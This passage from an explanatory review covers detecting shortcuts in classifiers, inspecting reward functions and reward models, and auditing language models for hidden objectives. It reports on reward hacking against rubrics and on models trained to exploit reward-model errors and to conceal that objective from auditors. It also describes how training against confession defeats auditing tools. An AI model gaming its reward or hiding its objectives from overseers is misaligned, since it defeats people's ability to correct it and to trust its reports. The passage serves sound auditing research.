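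2. The system runs the code on labelled examples and keeps patterns that are associated with a label. It corrects for the number of tests and checks each association again on a separate part of the data. This reduced 625 proposals to 10.
3. For each remaining pattern, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and a different language model checks the rewriting. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the system counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.
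4. Engineers use the verified patterns to rebalance the training data and retrain all or part of the classifier.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, used six. The table shows four of the patterns. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio in the data | Average change in the label's probability after removal | Used by |
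|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 points | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

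Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong association in the data. They are right in general, but this row is weak evidence. Removing the pattern changed the probability almost as much as removing negations did. The pattern also appears in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect a real effect. The RoBERTa results are better evidence, because three patterns that BERT used had effects close to zero in all three RoBERTa training runs.

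The system also correctly avoided classing words such as "stupid" and "superb" as shortcuts in film reviews, although they predict the rating. An edit that removes these words but keeps the review's meaning has to express the same opinion in other words, so the classifier's answer barely changed.

An intervention test can show that a model uses a pattern, but people still have to decide whether that use is wanted, tolerable or forbidden. In the tests on toxic comments, for example, the classifiers used all ten patterns the system proposed. Six of these included words for religions, races or sexual orientations, and removing the religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points. That is a serious fault, since a comment isn't toxic just because it mentions Muslims. But the largest effect, 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot", which most people would expect a toxic comment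 detector to use.

The system often removed several patterns from a comment at once, so the figure for each pattern is an upper limit on its effect. The system also can't find shortcuts that are hard to write as code, such as a topic or a writing style.

The repairs raised BERT's accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as an earlier method that relied on hand-labelled groups (70.1%). Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. When the researchers chose the patterns by simple word statistics, all ten were insults, and accuracy on the worst group reached only 64.8%.

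UNMASK finds shortcuts from the training data and the classifier's outputs, without any of the three kinds of explanation. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't compare the shortcuts it proposes with those suggested by attribution maps, so it's unclear which method finds more. The approach is harder to apply to images, because people can't easily write "the patient's shoulders are too high" as a line of code.

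Other systems from 2026 find possible shortcuts in different ways. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, use attribution to extract the parts of a recording that explain a decision. Audio models describe these clips, a language model lists the recurring concepts, and people check the list. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses image captions and a language model to propose unexpected associations in models that link images with text. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how an image model's internal concepts feed into one another, and looks for concepts that the model relies on but that rarely appear with the class in unbiased data.

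### From a suspicion to a repaired model

These results suggest an order of work, here for a hospital that is checking a network for collapsed lungs:

1. **List suspects.** Ask where the positive and negative images came from, compare average images from each source, and consult the people who take the X-rays. A language model can add suggestions. The list might include chest drains, side markers, portable scanners and image sharpness.
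2. **Explain.** Compute attribution maps for images that contain each suspect, using the class that the suspect would favour. Look at a random sample of other maps as well, and add anything strange to the list.
3. **Intervene.** Add, remove or swap each suspect and record how the output changes. Make comparable changes to irrelevant parts of the image as a control. Test suspects that the maps didn't highlight too, especially ones such as sharpness.
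4. **Change the data.** Collect or create images in which the shortcut and the diagnosis don't go together, such as collapsed lungs without drains, and retrain the network.
5. **Test again.** Repeat the interventions on the retrained network, and measure its accuracy on patients for whom the old shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The last two steps are difficult when data are scarce. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting image classifiers, using small datasets in which the shortcut almost always agreed with the label. Methods that used explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent method creates slightly altered images that would change the classifier's decision and adds them to the training data.

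Most of the other methods required labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Labelling by hand is often impractical, so the researchers also tried SpRAy, a program that groups images with similar attribution maps. It worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images were exceptions to the shortcut.

The same shortage makes it hard to tell whether a repair worked. Suppose a hospital sets aside 200 X-rays to choose between repaired networks, and only four of those X-rays show a collapsed lung without a drain. Getting one of the four wrong lowers the measured accuracy for those patients by 25 percentage points, so the hospital could easily pick the wrong network. It would need more such patients to choose with any confidence.

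## Inspecting a reward function or reward model

An inspector can find a shortcut in an X-ray network only after someone has trained the network. In reinforcement learning, inspection can often start earlier, because the reward is a separate function that exists before the agent does. Anyone who can run this function can see how much reward it gives for each step and compare that with the intended task.

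*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives two reasons to inspect a reward function. First, a goal can be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a passenger in a strange city can't predict the driver's turns, but can predict that the car will reach the airport. Second, when a trained agent behaves badly, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the training failed.

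Reading the reward can't reveal faults that arise later, during training. In the coin game, the reward was correct and the agent still learned to run to the coin's old location. Watching the agent can miss a faulty reward, because the fault may do no harm in the training environment and a great deal elsewhere. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* describes a way to check what a model learned from its feedback. The researchers use probes to estimate, from a language model's internal activity, what feedback it has learned to expect, and compare this with the feedback it received.

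### Different numbers, same behaviour

Even a short hand-written reward function can mislead its reader. Suppose an agent starts in state A and can move to B. From B it can stay, return to A or finish at C. The designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching C and 0 for any other move. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

An engineer then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. The function Φ, called a potential, can assign any number to each state, except that final states get 0. With Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(A) = Φ(C) = 0, every reward changes:

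| Move | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| B to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |

The agent earns the same total from each path as it did under the original reward, although the right-hand column appears to favour going to B and avoiding C. Going straight to C earns 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, as before. Going to B and staying there for ever earns 9 at first and then loses 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 9 − 9 = 0, also as before. The added terms cancel because the agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it, one discounted step later. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no action can change that. Engineers often add such terms on purpose, to give an agent hints along the way, and call this reward shaping.

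Comparing two rewards number by number is therefore useless. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores shaping. It first puts each reward r into a standard form:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. A potential shifts the average reward for leaving each state, so the averages in the formula cancel the potential's effect. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. The correlation is also unaffected by differences of scale, which don't change the best policy either. In experiments, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would do, even in new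 environments.

Later work found weaknesses in EPIC. Its averages include moves that may never happen, such as jumping straight from A to C, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on moves unlike its training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with samples that contain few of the possible moves. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, where soundness roughly means that if two rewards are close, optimising one instead of the other loses little of what is attainable.

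All these distances compare one reward with another. A team that already had the right reward would have no reason to learn one, so in practice the distances are mostly useful for showing that two learned rewards disagree.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose a method that needs only the reward. It searches for the potential that makes the reward simplest, for instance by minimising the average size of its values, and shows the inspector the result. In the three-state example, the smallest equivalent reward is 0 for moving to B and for finishing at C, −0.1 for staying at B and −0.19 for going back to A. This reward is easy to check because it penalises only wasted moves, although the designer never wrote it.

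On a ten-by-ten grid, Jenner and Gleave's method turned confusing shaped rewards back into something close to the originals. Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons remained noisy. Since the method had worked on shaped versions of the true reward, this noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave also warn that equivalent rewards can differ in how easily an agent learns from them, so an agent may behave differently in practice even though the best policy is the same.

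### Learned rewards that track the wrong thing

Michaud and colleagues trained networks to predict the true reward in simple games, which is easier than learning from human feedback. In one game, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which appeared at random in one of two corners. The network saw images from before and after each step. The agent covers the block on reaching it, so the true rule uses the earlier image to locate the goal.

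A saliency map showed that the first image had almost no effect on the network's output. The researchers guessed that the network gave a reward whenever no goal was visible, and tested this by editing the images. The output was close to 1 when they removed the goal, and close to 0 when they added a second goal, even if the agent had just reached the first.

They then trained agents in a version of the game with goals in both corners. The network's outputs were badly wrong there, about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Agents trained on them still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal gave a slightly higher reward than anything else. The same network would fail if the game contained an object that removed all the goals, because it would reward the agent for touching that object.

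In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward mostly responded to the score display, which changes when a player earns a point. Removing the display made the learned reward's outputs much noisier. Agents trained on the noisy reward still scored 540, compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward without the display. Saliency maps and edited images revealed unintended relations in both games, but they couldn't show which ones would harm an agent. To learn that, an inspector has to check whether the reward still ranks the available courses of action correctly.

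Later research has taken two approaches. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) keeps the opaque reward and explains it afterwards using altered sequences of behaviour. In *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*, Kalra and Brown learn a readable reward from the start, although restricting the reward to a readable form can reduce performance.

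### Scoring every one-word answer

Reward models for language models have a version of the shaping problem. Training on pairs of answers determines only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 50 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the training loss. Inspectors therefore compare the scores of answers to the same prompt.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, which was about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2.

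Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "freedom". Both gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups, including "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that these words appear mostly in the rejected answers of the training data, which would make the low scores a side effect of training for harmlessness.

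They also compared the models' rankings with a human ranking based on 1.8 million votes from a website where visitors rank people, things and ideas. The models' average rank correlation was 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with each other, where 1 means identical order. Of about 7,500 items, "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. The site's visitors aren't a representative sample, but a gap that large needs an explanation.

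Some of the differences come from the language model that developers turn into a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Gemma reward models with identical preference data and settings. The Llama models ranked words about achievement higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher, a difference that reading the preference data alone would not have revealed. With 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Mostly removing the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, and a similar gap remained in two models that other researchers had trained, by a different method, on more than 630,000.

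### Sparse autoencoders and preference data

People usually ask language models for answers longer than one word. To study these longer answers, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that a person may be able to name. It is harder to name what a single unit represents, because each unit tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has units, with each feature corresponding to its own direction across many units.

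A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. An encoder converts the activity x into a longer list of feature strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds x by adding up the feature directions in those strengths. Training minimises a loss that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives in its standard form:

‖x − decoder(z)‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Suppose x is (0.6, 0.8) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can rebuild x with strengths 0.6 and 0.8, for a penalty of 1.4λ. The third can rebuild it alone with strength 1, for a penalty of λ, so training favours the single feature. Someone then names a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but the name is a guess and needs testing.

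Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied the method to preference data. They converted both answers in each pair into numerical summaries of their text and trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between them, with 32 features of which about four were active per pair. A language model described each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strong. The researchers dropped any description that failed to predict where else the feature was active. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, allowing for length. These are some of the results:

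| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbot answers) | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF (ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment (answers written to reflect diverse values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

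Across seven datasets, the features captured about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's advantage over guessing. They also showed that LMArena voters disfavored refusals while HH-RLHF raters often favored them, so developers who mix datasets may be combining contradictory instructions.

The sustainability result shows that a feature's name isn't enough to explain why raters disliked it. Three quarters of those raters placed themselves on the political left or centre, and the examples suggest that they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic even where it is relevant.

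These are correlations, but Movva and colleagues tested the refusal feature by reversing the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where it was strongest and retraining a reward model. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gets 25%), with no loss on other skills. A developer could have made this repair before training anything on the data.

Other teams apply sparse autoencoders to the reward model itself. *SAFER* (2025) uses them to find safety-related features, and tests these features by corrupting and cleaning the preference data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model, so an inspector can trace each score to a few features. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), however, the differences between two classes of answers were small and spread over many features.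 One of the two features the researchers interpreted also responded to common function words.

### Measuring a bias by rewriting answers

An inspector who already suspects a bias can measure it with only query access to the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that each exaggerated one trait, then compared the reward model's scores for the original and rewritten answers. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per trait, because scoring a trait highly is a fault only if people don't prefer it too.

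The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. They preferred longer answers only 60.1% of the time, but that was still well out of line with human judgement. Retraining on examples in which the exaggerated answer loses reduced average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

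Attempts to remove a reward model's bias can also overcorrect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models school mathematics questions with a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a padded version of it (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). Padding shouldn't affect how often the correct answer beats the incorrect one. It made the correct answer win more often in the oldest model, but less often in several newer ones, which developers had trained on data chosen to remove the bias toward longer answers. Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

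Fein and colleagues then used white-box access to remove biases without retraining. They took the difference between a model's average internal activity on padded answers and on concise ones as a direction p, then subtracted the part of the activity h along p, giving h − (p·h)p. This reduced the biases about length, hedging and the order of answers, with no significant loss of accuracy. The method did not work on sycophancy or a preference for particular models' writing styles, probably because no single direction captures them.

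Inspectors who have no hypothesis about what a reward model rewards can ask a language model to propose one. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model two answers and asked which traits had earned one of them the higher score. They tested each proposed trait by adding it to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35% to 38% of the traits proposed by GPT-4o raised the score when added and lowered it when removed. Training smaller models on the results of such tests raised the figure to between 38% and 48%. Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting of the answers, but a plausible explanation for a high score is still more likely than not to fail the test.

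### Whether a readable reward is a safe one

Developers can avoid much of this investigation by building the reward from named parts. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) computes the score from concepts such as helpfulness and correctness. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits a linear model to 50 traits described in words, so anyone can read the weight of each trait. On one dataset, "includes educational content" has a weight of 0.283 and clear sections have a weight of 0.206. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a set of preferences into written principles. Rubrics take this approach furthest, because people or models write the criteria before training starts.

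A readable reward is still a proxy, and a strong optimiser may find ways to satisfy it that its readers never considered. The best evidence for this is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions, with another model marking each answer against a rubric. Three stronger models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the trained model had newly earned credit for and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected.

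With GPT-4o-mini as the marker, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. The false credit often went to answers that met only one half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the marker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Training with the better marker didn't improve the answers overall. Three judges favoured the trained model over the original on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but favoured the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

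An imbalance in the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being true or for leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. We would expect this from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis of omitted attributes. The imbalance is a likely cause but not a proven one, because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, relied on AI judges, and didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics.

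People can therefore read every line of a reward and still get a worse model from it, as the objection says. But anyone could have counted those weights before training, which nobody can do with an opaque reward model. The count would have been a reason to add penalties for false or irrelevant claims. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes this approach, repairing rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes any one list harder to exploit. It also reports that on unfamiliar tasks, quality first rises and then falls as training on a rubric continues, as earlier researchers had measured with opaque reward models. Even developers who have read a rubric carefully should therefore compare answers from several stages of training, using judges who can't see the rubric.

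## Checking what a language model learned to pursue

Even with a sound reward, training can produce a model that pursues something else, as it did in the coin game. An inspector can ask a language model what it learned, which doesn't work with an X-ray network. The answers are easy to get and often useful. But training shapes a model's account of itself just as it shapes its other outputs, so a plausible account may have little to do with how the model works.

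In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), for example, Anthropic researchers taught a chatbot that reward models give high scores to recipes with chocolate, then trained it to seek high scores. The chatbot added chocolate to a sushi recipe, but when a tester asked why, it replied vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour.

Self-description also makes inspection tools harder to evaluate. If asking a model would reveal the same information that a tool extracts from its internal activity, the tool looks successful but adds nothing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando* and argue that any test of such a tool needs a comparison with what queries alone can reveal.

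### The case for looking inside

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability" because it concerns what a model optimises for. They ask how anyone could credibly claim, without understanding a model's decisions, that it has no capacity for deception. They also ask how anyone could use queries alone to check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour. If the trigger is a specific eight-letter string, there are about 209 billion candidates, and a tester who tries a million of them has roughly a one in 209,000 chance of finding it.

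This is a good argument that testing isn't enough, but it doesn't follow that current interpretability tools can do what testing can't. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is still a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public. They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset).

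Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, takes a narrower view of when to inspect a model's internals. Marks thinks ordinary methods are better for problems that are visible in a model's behaviour. Inspection would matter most for models that behave well for the wrong reasons. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues compare such a model to a corporate spy who does the job well while secretly pursuing another agenda. The two positions are compatible, since a hidden backdoor is also invisible in ordinary behaviour. They differ mainly on how much alignment work would need inspection.

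### A model trained to please its grader

In 2025 Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden objective so that they could test whether auditors would find it. They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chatbot, and invented 52 errors that reward models might make. For example, a reward model might favour recipes with chocolate, prefer an unidiomatic style of naming variables in Python code, or penalise advice to see a doctor. The training had three parts:

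1. The researchers trained the model on AI-written documents that presented the 52 errors as real. The documents imitated paper abstracts, company memos and blog posts, and they traced the errors to an imaginary Oxford study.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that made those errors. They held back the other five.
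3. They trained it to keep its objective secret. One of the 47 errors was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to being influenced by such flaws. The reinforcement learning also included hostile questions designed to draw out an admission.

A model that exploited the 47 errors might simply have learned 47 separate habits. Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective only if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including new ones. They therefore looked for behaviour that the training had never rewarded. For each error they calculated

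exploitation rate = (answers that exploit the error) / (answers that could have exploited it)

In ordinary conversations, this rate rose substantially for the five held-out errors as well as for the 47.

A second test also used errors that were not in the documents. The researchers showed the model several news articles, including one reporting that reward models favor code blocks, and then asked about a different article. In answering a question about solar panels, the model included a pointless code block. To check that it wasn't adopting every preference it read about, they repeated the test with articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, and subtracted the second rate from the first. A model that used code blocks in 40% of answers after reading about reward models and 10% after reading about mathematicians would score 30 points. The score was near zero for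 the original model and for the version trained only on the documents, and it rose during the later training.

Models given the same training without the documents showed much less of this behaviour, so what the model had learned about reward models helped produce the generalisation.

### How three teams found the objective

The researchers gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about its training. After an open-ended search, each team had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list other habits with the same cause. The poem habit was one of the five held-out errors, so the later training data contained no examples of it. To succeed, a team had to attribute the habit to reward-model errors and name more than 90% of them.

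| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd answers, then sparse autoencoder features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prompts that drew out secrets, then searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

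The training data included 4.5 million text sequences, about 450 of which contained the invented documents. Teams 1, 2 and 3 all solved the game by finding some of these documents, which made the full list of errors easy to get.

A member of Team 1 ran the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" through the model and examined the features that the sentence activated. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward-model errors, and the training examples for that feature led the researcher to the documents. Team 2 started with the model's odd answers and followed related features until it found a similar feature.

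Team 3 began the model's answers with phrases such as "I should remember not to mention" and let the model continue. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it happened to find a document through an invented name that the AI-written texts kept reusing.

Team 4 noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but identified fewer than 15% of the habits. Without the training data, the team couldn't rule out that someone had trained each habit into the model directly. Team 3 solved the game without using the weights, so training data and queries were enough, and the data was probably what Team 4 most needed.

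Team 1's quick success was weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning without using the audited model. The search ranked one of the invented documents 20th.

The features were more useful when auditors began from an example of the behaviour. A search for text like a chocolate recipe finds other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. Strengthening or weakening such features changed how likely the model was to produce the odd text. This is some evidence that the features influence the behaviour, although for some errors the change went in the wrong direction and the researchers couldn't explain why.

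The game was easier than a real audit in one important way, because part of the training data stated the cause of the behaviour outright. Four teams are also too few to rank the methods, especially since the teams differed in size. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can in principle help such audits, but that more blind tests are needed to establish its practical value.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and trained it more strongly against confessing. Two methods that had exposed the errors in the original model essentially failed on the rebuilt one. The first method, having the model write the user's side of a conversation, had exposed the errors in 1.2% of the original model's samples. The second, having it complete a description of its own odd behaviour, had exposed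 them in 11.4%.

A feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama still became active when the rebuilt model exploited an error, whether by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. It also responded to the invented documents. But it responded to chemistry and other technical text too, and the researchers didn't test whether an auditor would have recognised its importance.

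### Tools against a model's own explanation

Zhong and colleagues' Pando benchmark measures how much inspecting a model adds to querying it. It consists of 720 small language models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might be given ten named attributes of a car and decide whether to buy it, using a decision tree that depends on one to four of them.

The researchers trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give no explanation, and some to give a confident explanation based on attributes that the rule didn't use. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, with the output of at most one tool, and predicted the model's decisions on 90 other cases. The table shows the agent's average accuracy, give or take about 2 points.

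| Information added to the ten decisions | Models trained without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
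| Circuit tracing (how internal features feed into one another) | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When explanations were absent or false, the two gradient-based methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, and no other internal tool helped reliably. When explanations were true, no tool beat simply asking for them.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the decisions already seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. For an ideal predictor,

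gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the information the tool gives about the decision beyond D, V and X. If the explanation determines every decision, I is zero and no tool can help. If I is 0.005 nats, the gain can't exceed √0.0025, or 5 percentage points.

The tools differed in whether they detected what the model used or only what it had read. After accounting for an attribute's identity and value, whether it belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores. It explained only 2% for the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. The attribute's identity alone explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores.

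An AI agent tried 78 variations over about 25 hours to test whether better engineering would help. Its best method improved on relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points. Even the best methods had trouble with complicated rules. When a rule used four attributes, no method reached 61% accuracy, and guessing would get about 50%.

These models were small and had clearly named inputs, which should make inspection easier. But Pando also limits what queries can reveal, because the agent can't choose which ten cases to see. An inspector who could change one attribute at a time, as the AI auditor did in the stroke-trial audit, would learn much more.

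### An AI auditor with different tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) let the auditor choose its own questions in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, or false solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, and combined each method with two ways of training the model not to confess.

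An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could use only ordinary chat.

The three best tools all worked through queries:

- Text completion has the model continue a passage instead of replying as an assistant. It raised success to 58.0%.
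- User sampling has the model write the user's next message. It reached 53.2%.
- Prefilling starts the model's answer for it, as Team 3 did. It reached 51.6%.

These gains depended on a second AI model that wrote a varied set of prompts for each tool. When the agent had to write its own prompts, none of the three tools did better than ordinary chat. The tools don't need access to the weights, though a supplier's chat window may not allow their use.

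Internal tools helped mainly on the easiest targets. For models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models given the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Steering the models towards honesty, by adding a direction to their internal activity, did more harm, reducing overall success to 22.3%. This was partly because steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

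In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders revealed the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 for ordinary chat. But prefilling and text completion, which don't examine a model's internals, each revealed it in 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence didn't always lead the agent to the answer. When a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might use such evidence better, so these results partly reflect the agent's skill. A company with limited time still has reason to try varied queries before building internal tools.

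### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

Pando and AuditBench both depend on behaviours that researchers planted in the models. If planting leaves unusual traces, the results may not apply to behaviours that arise in normal training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this by training the same behaviours into models in several ways. The models repeated false facts about baking cakes, favoured Italian food, or brought up submarines in conversations about the military. The researchers adjusted the training so that different versions displayed a behaviour about equally often, then compared how easily tools that examine a model's internals revealed it.

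The differences were large. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on models that had learned it directly. It averaged only 16.3% on 96 further models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers. Its rate was 10.8% when the researchers put the behaviour into the data for one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how real faults arise.

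Standard planted models may therefore make internal tools look better than they are. However, the models in this study had only about a billion parameters, and the best results generally came from comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. An auditor of a new commercial model may not have a suitable earlier version.

Planting can also damage a model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the Pando models and found that they kept only 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality and 46.7% of its score for the naturalness of written reasoning. Retraining them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so damage from planting may have made that tool look worse in Pando.

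Wang and colleagues then planted biases, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients, in models that answered medical questions. An internal tool revealed more about the dosing bias in models that kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias in models that kept more of their chat quality. These are correlations, and they don't support a simple correction for unrealistic planting. An auditor's success at finding a bias with queries alone depended strongly on how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

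Studying behaviours that nobody planted answers the objection more directly. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had an AI investigator look for surprising answers in ordinary conversations and test their causes by editing the prompts. For example, the model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output range of a short program in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had suggested a range that the program didn't follow.

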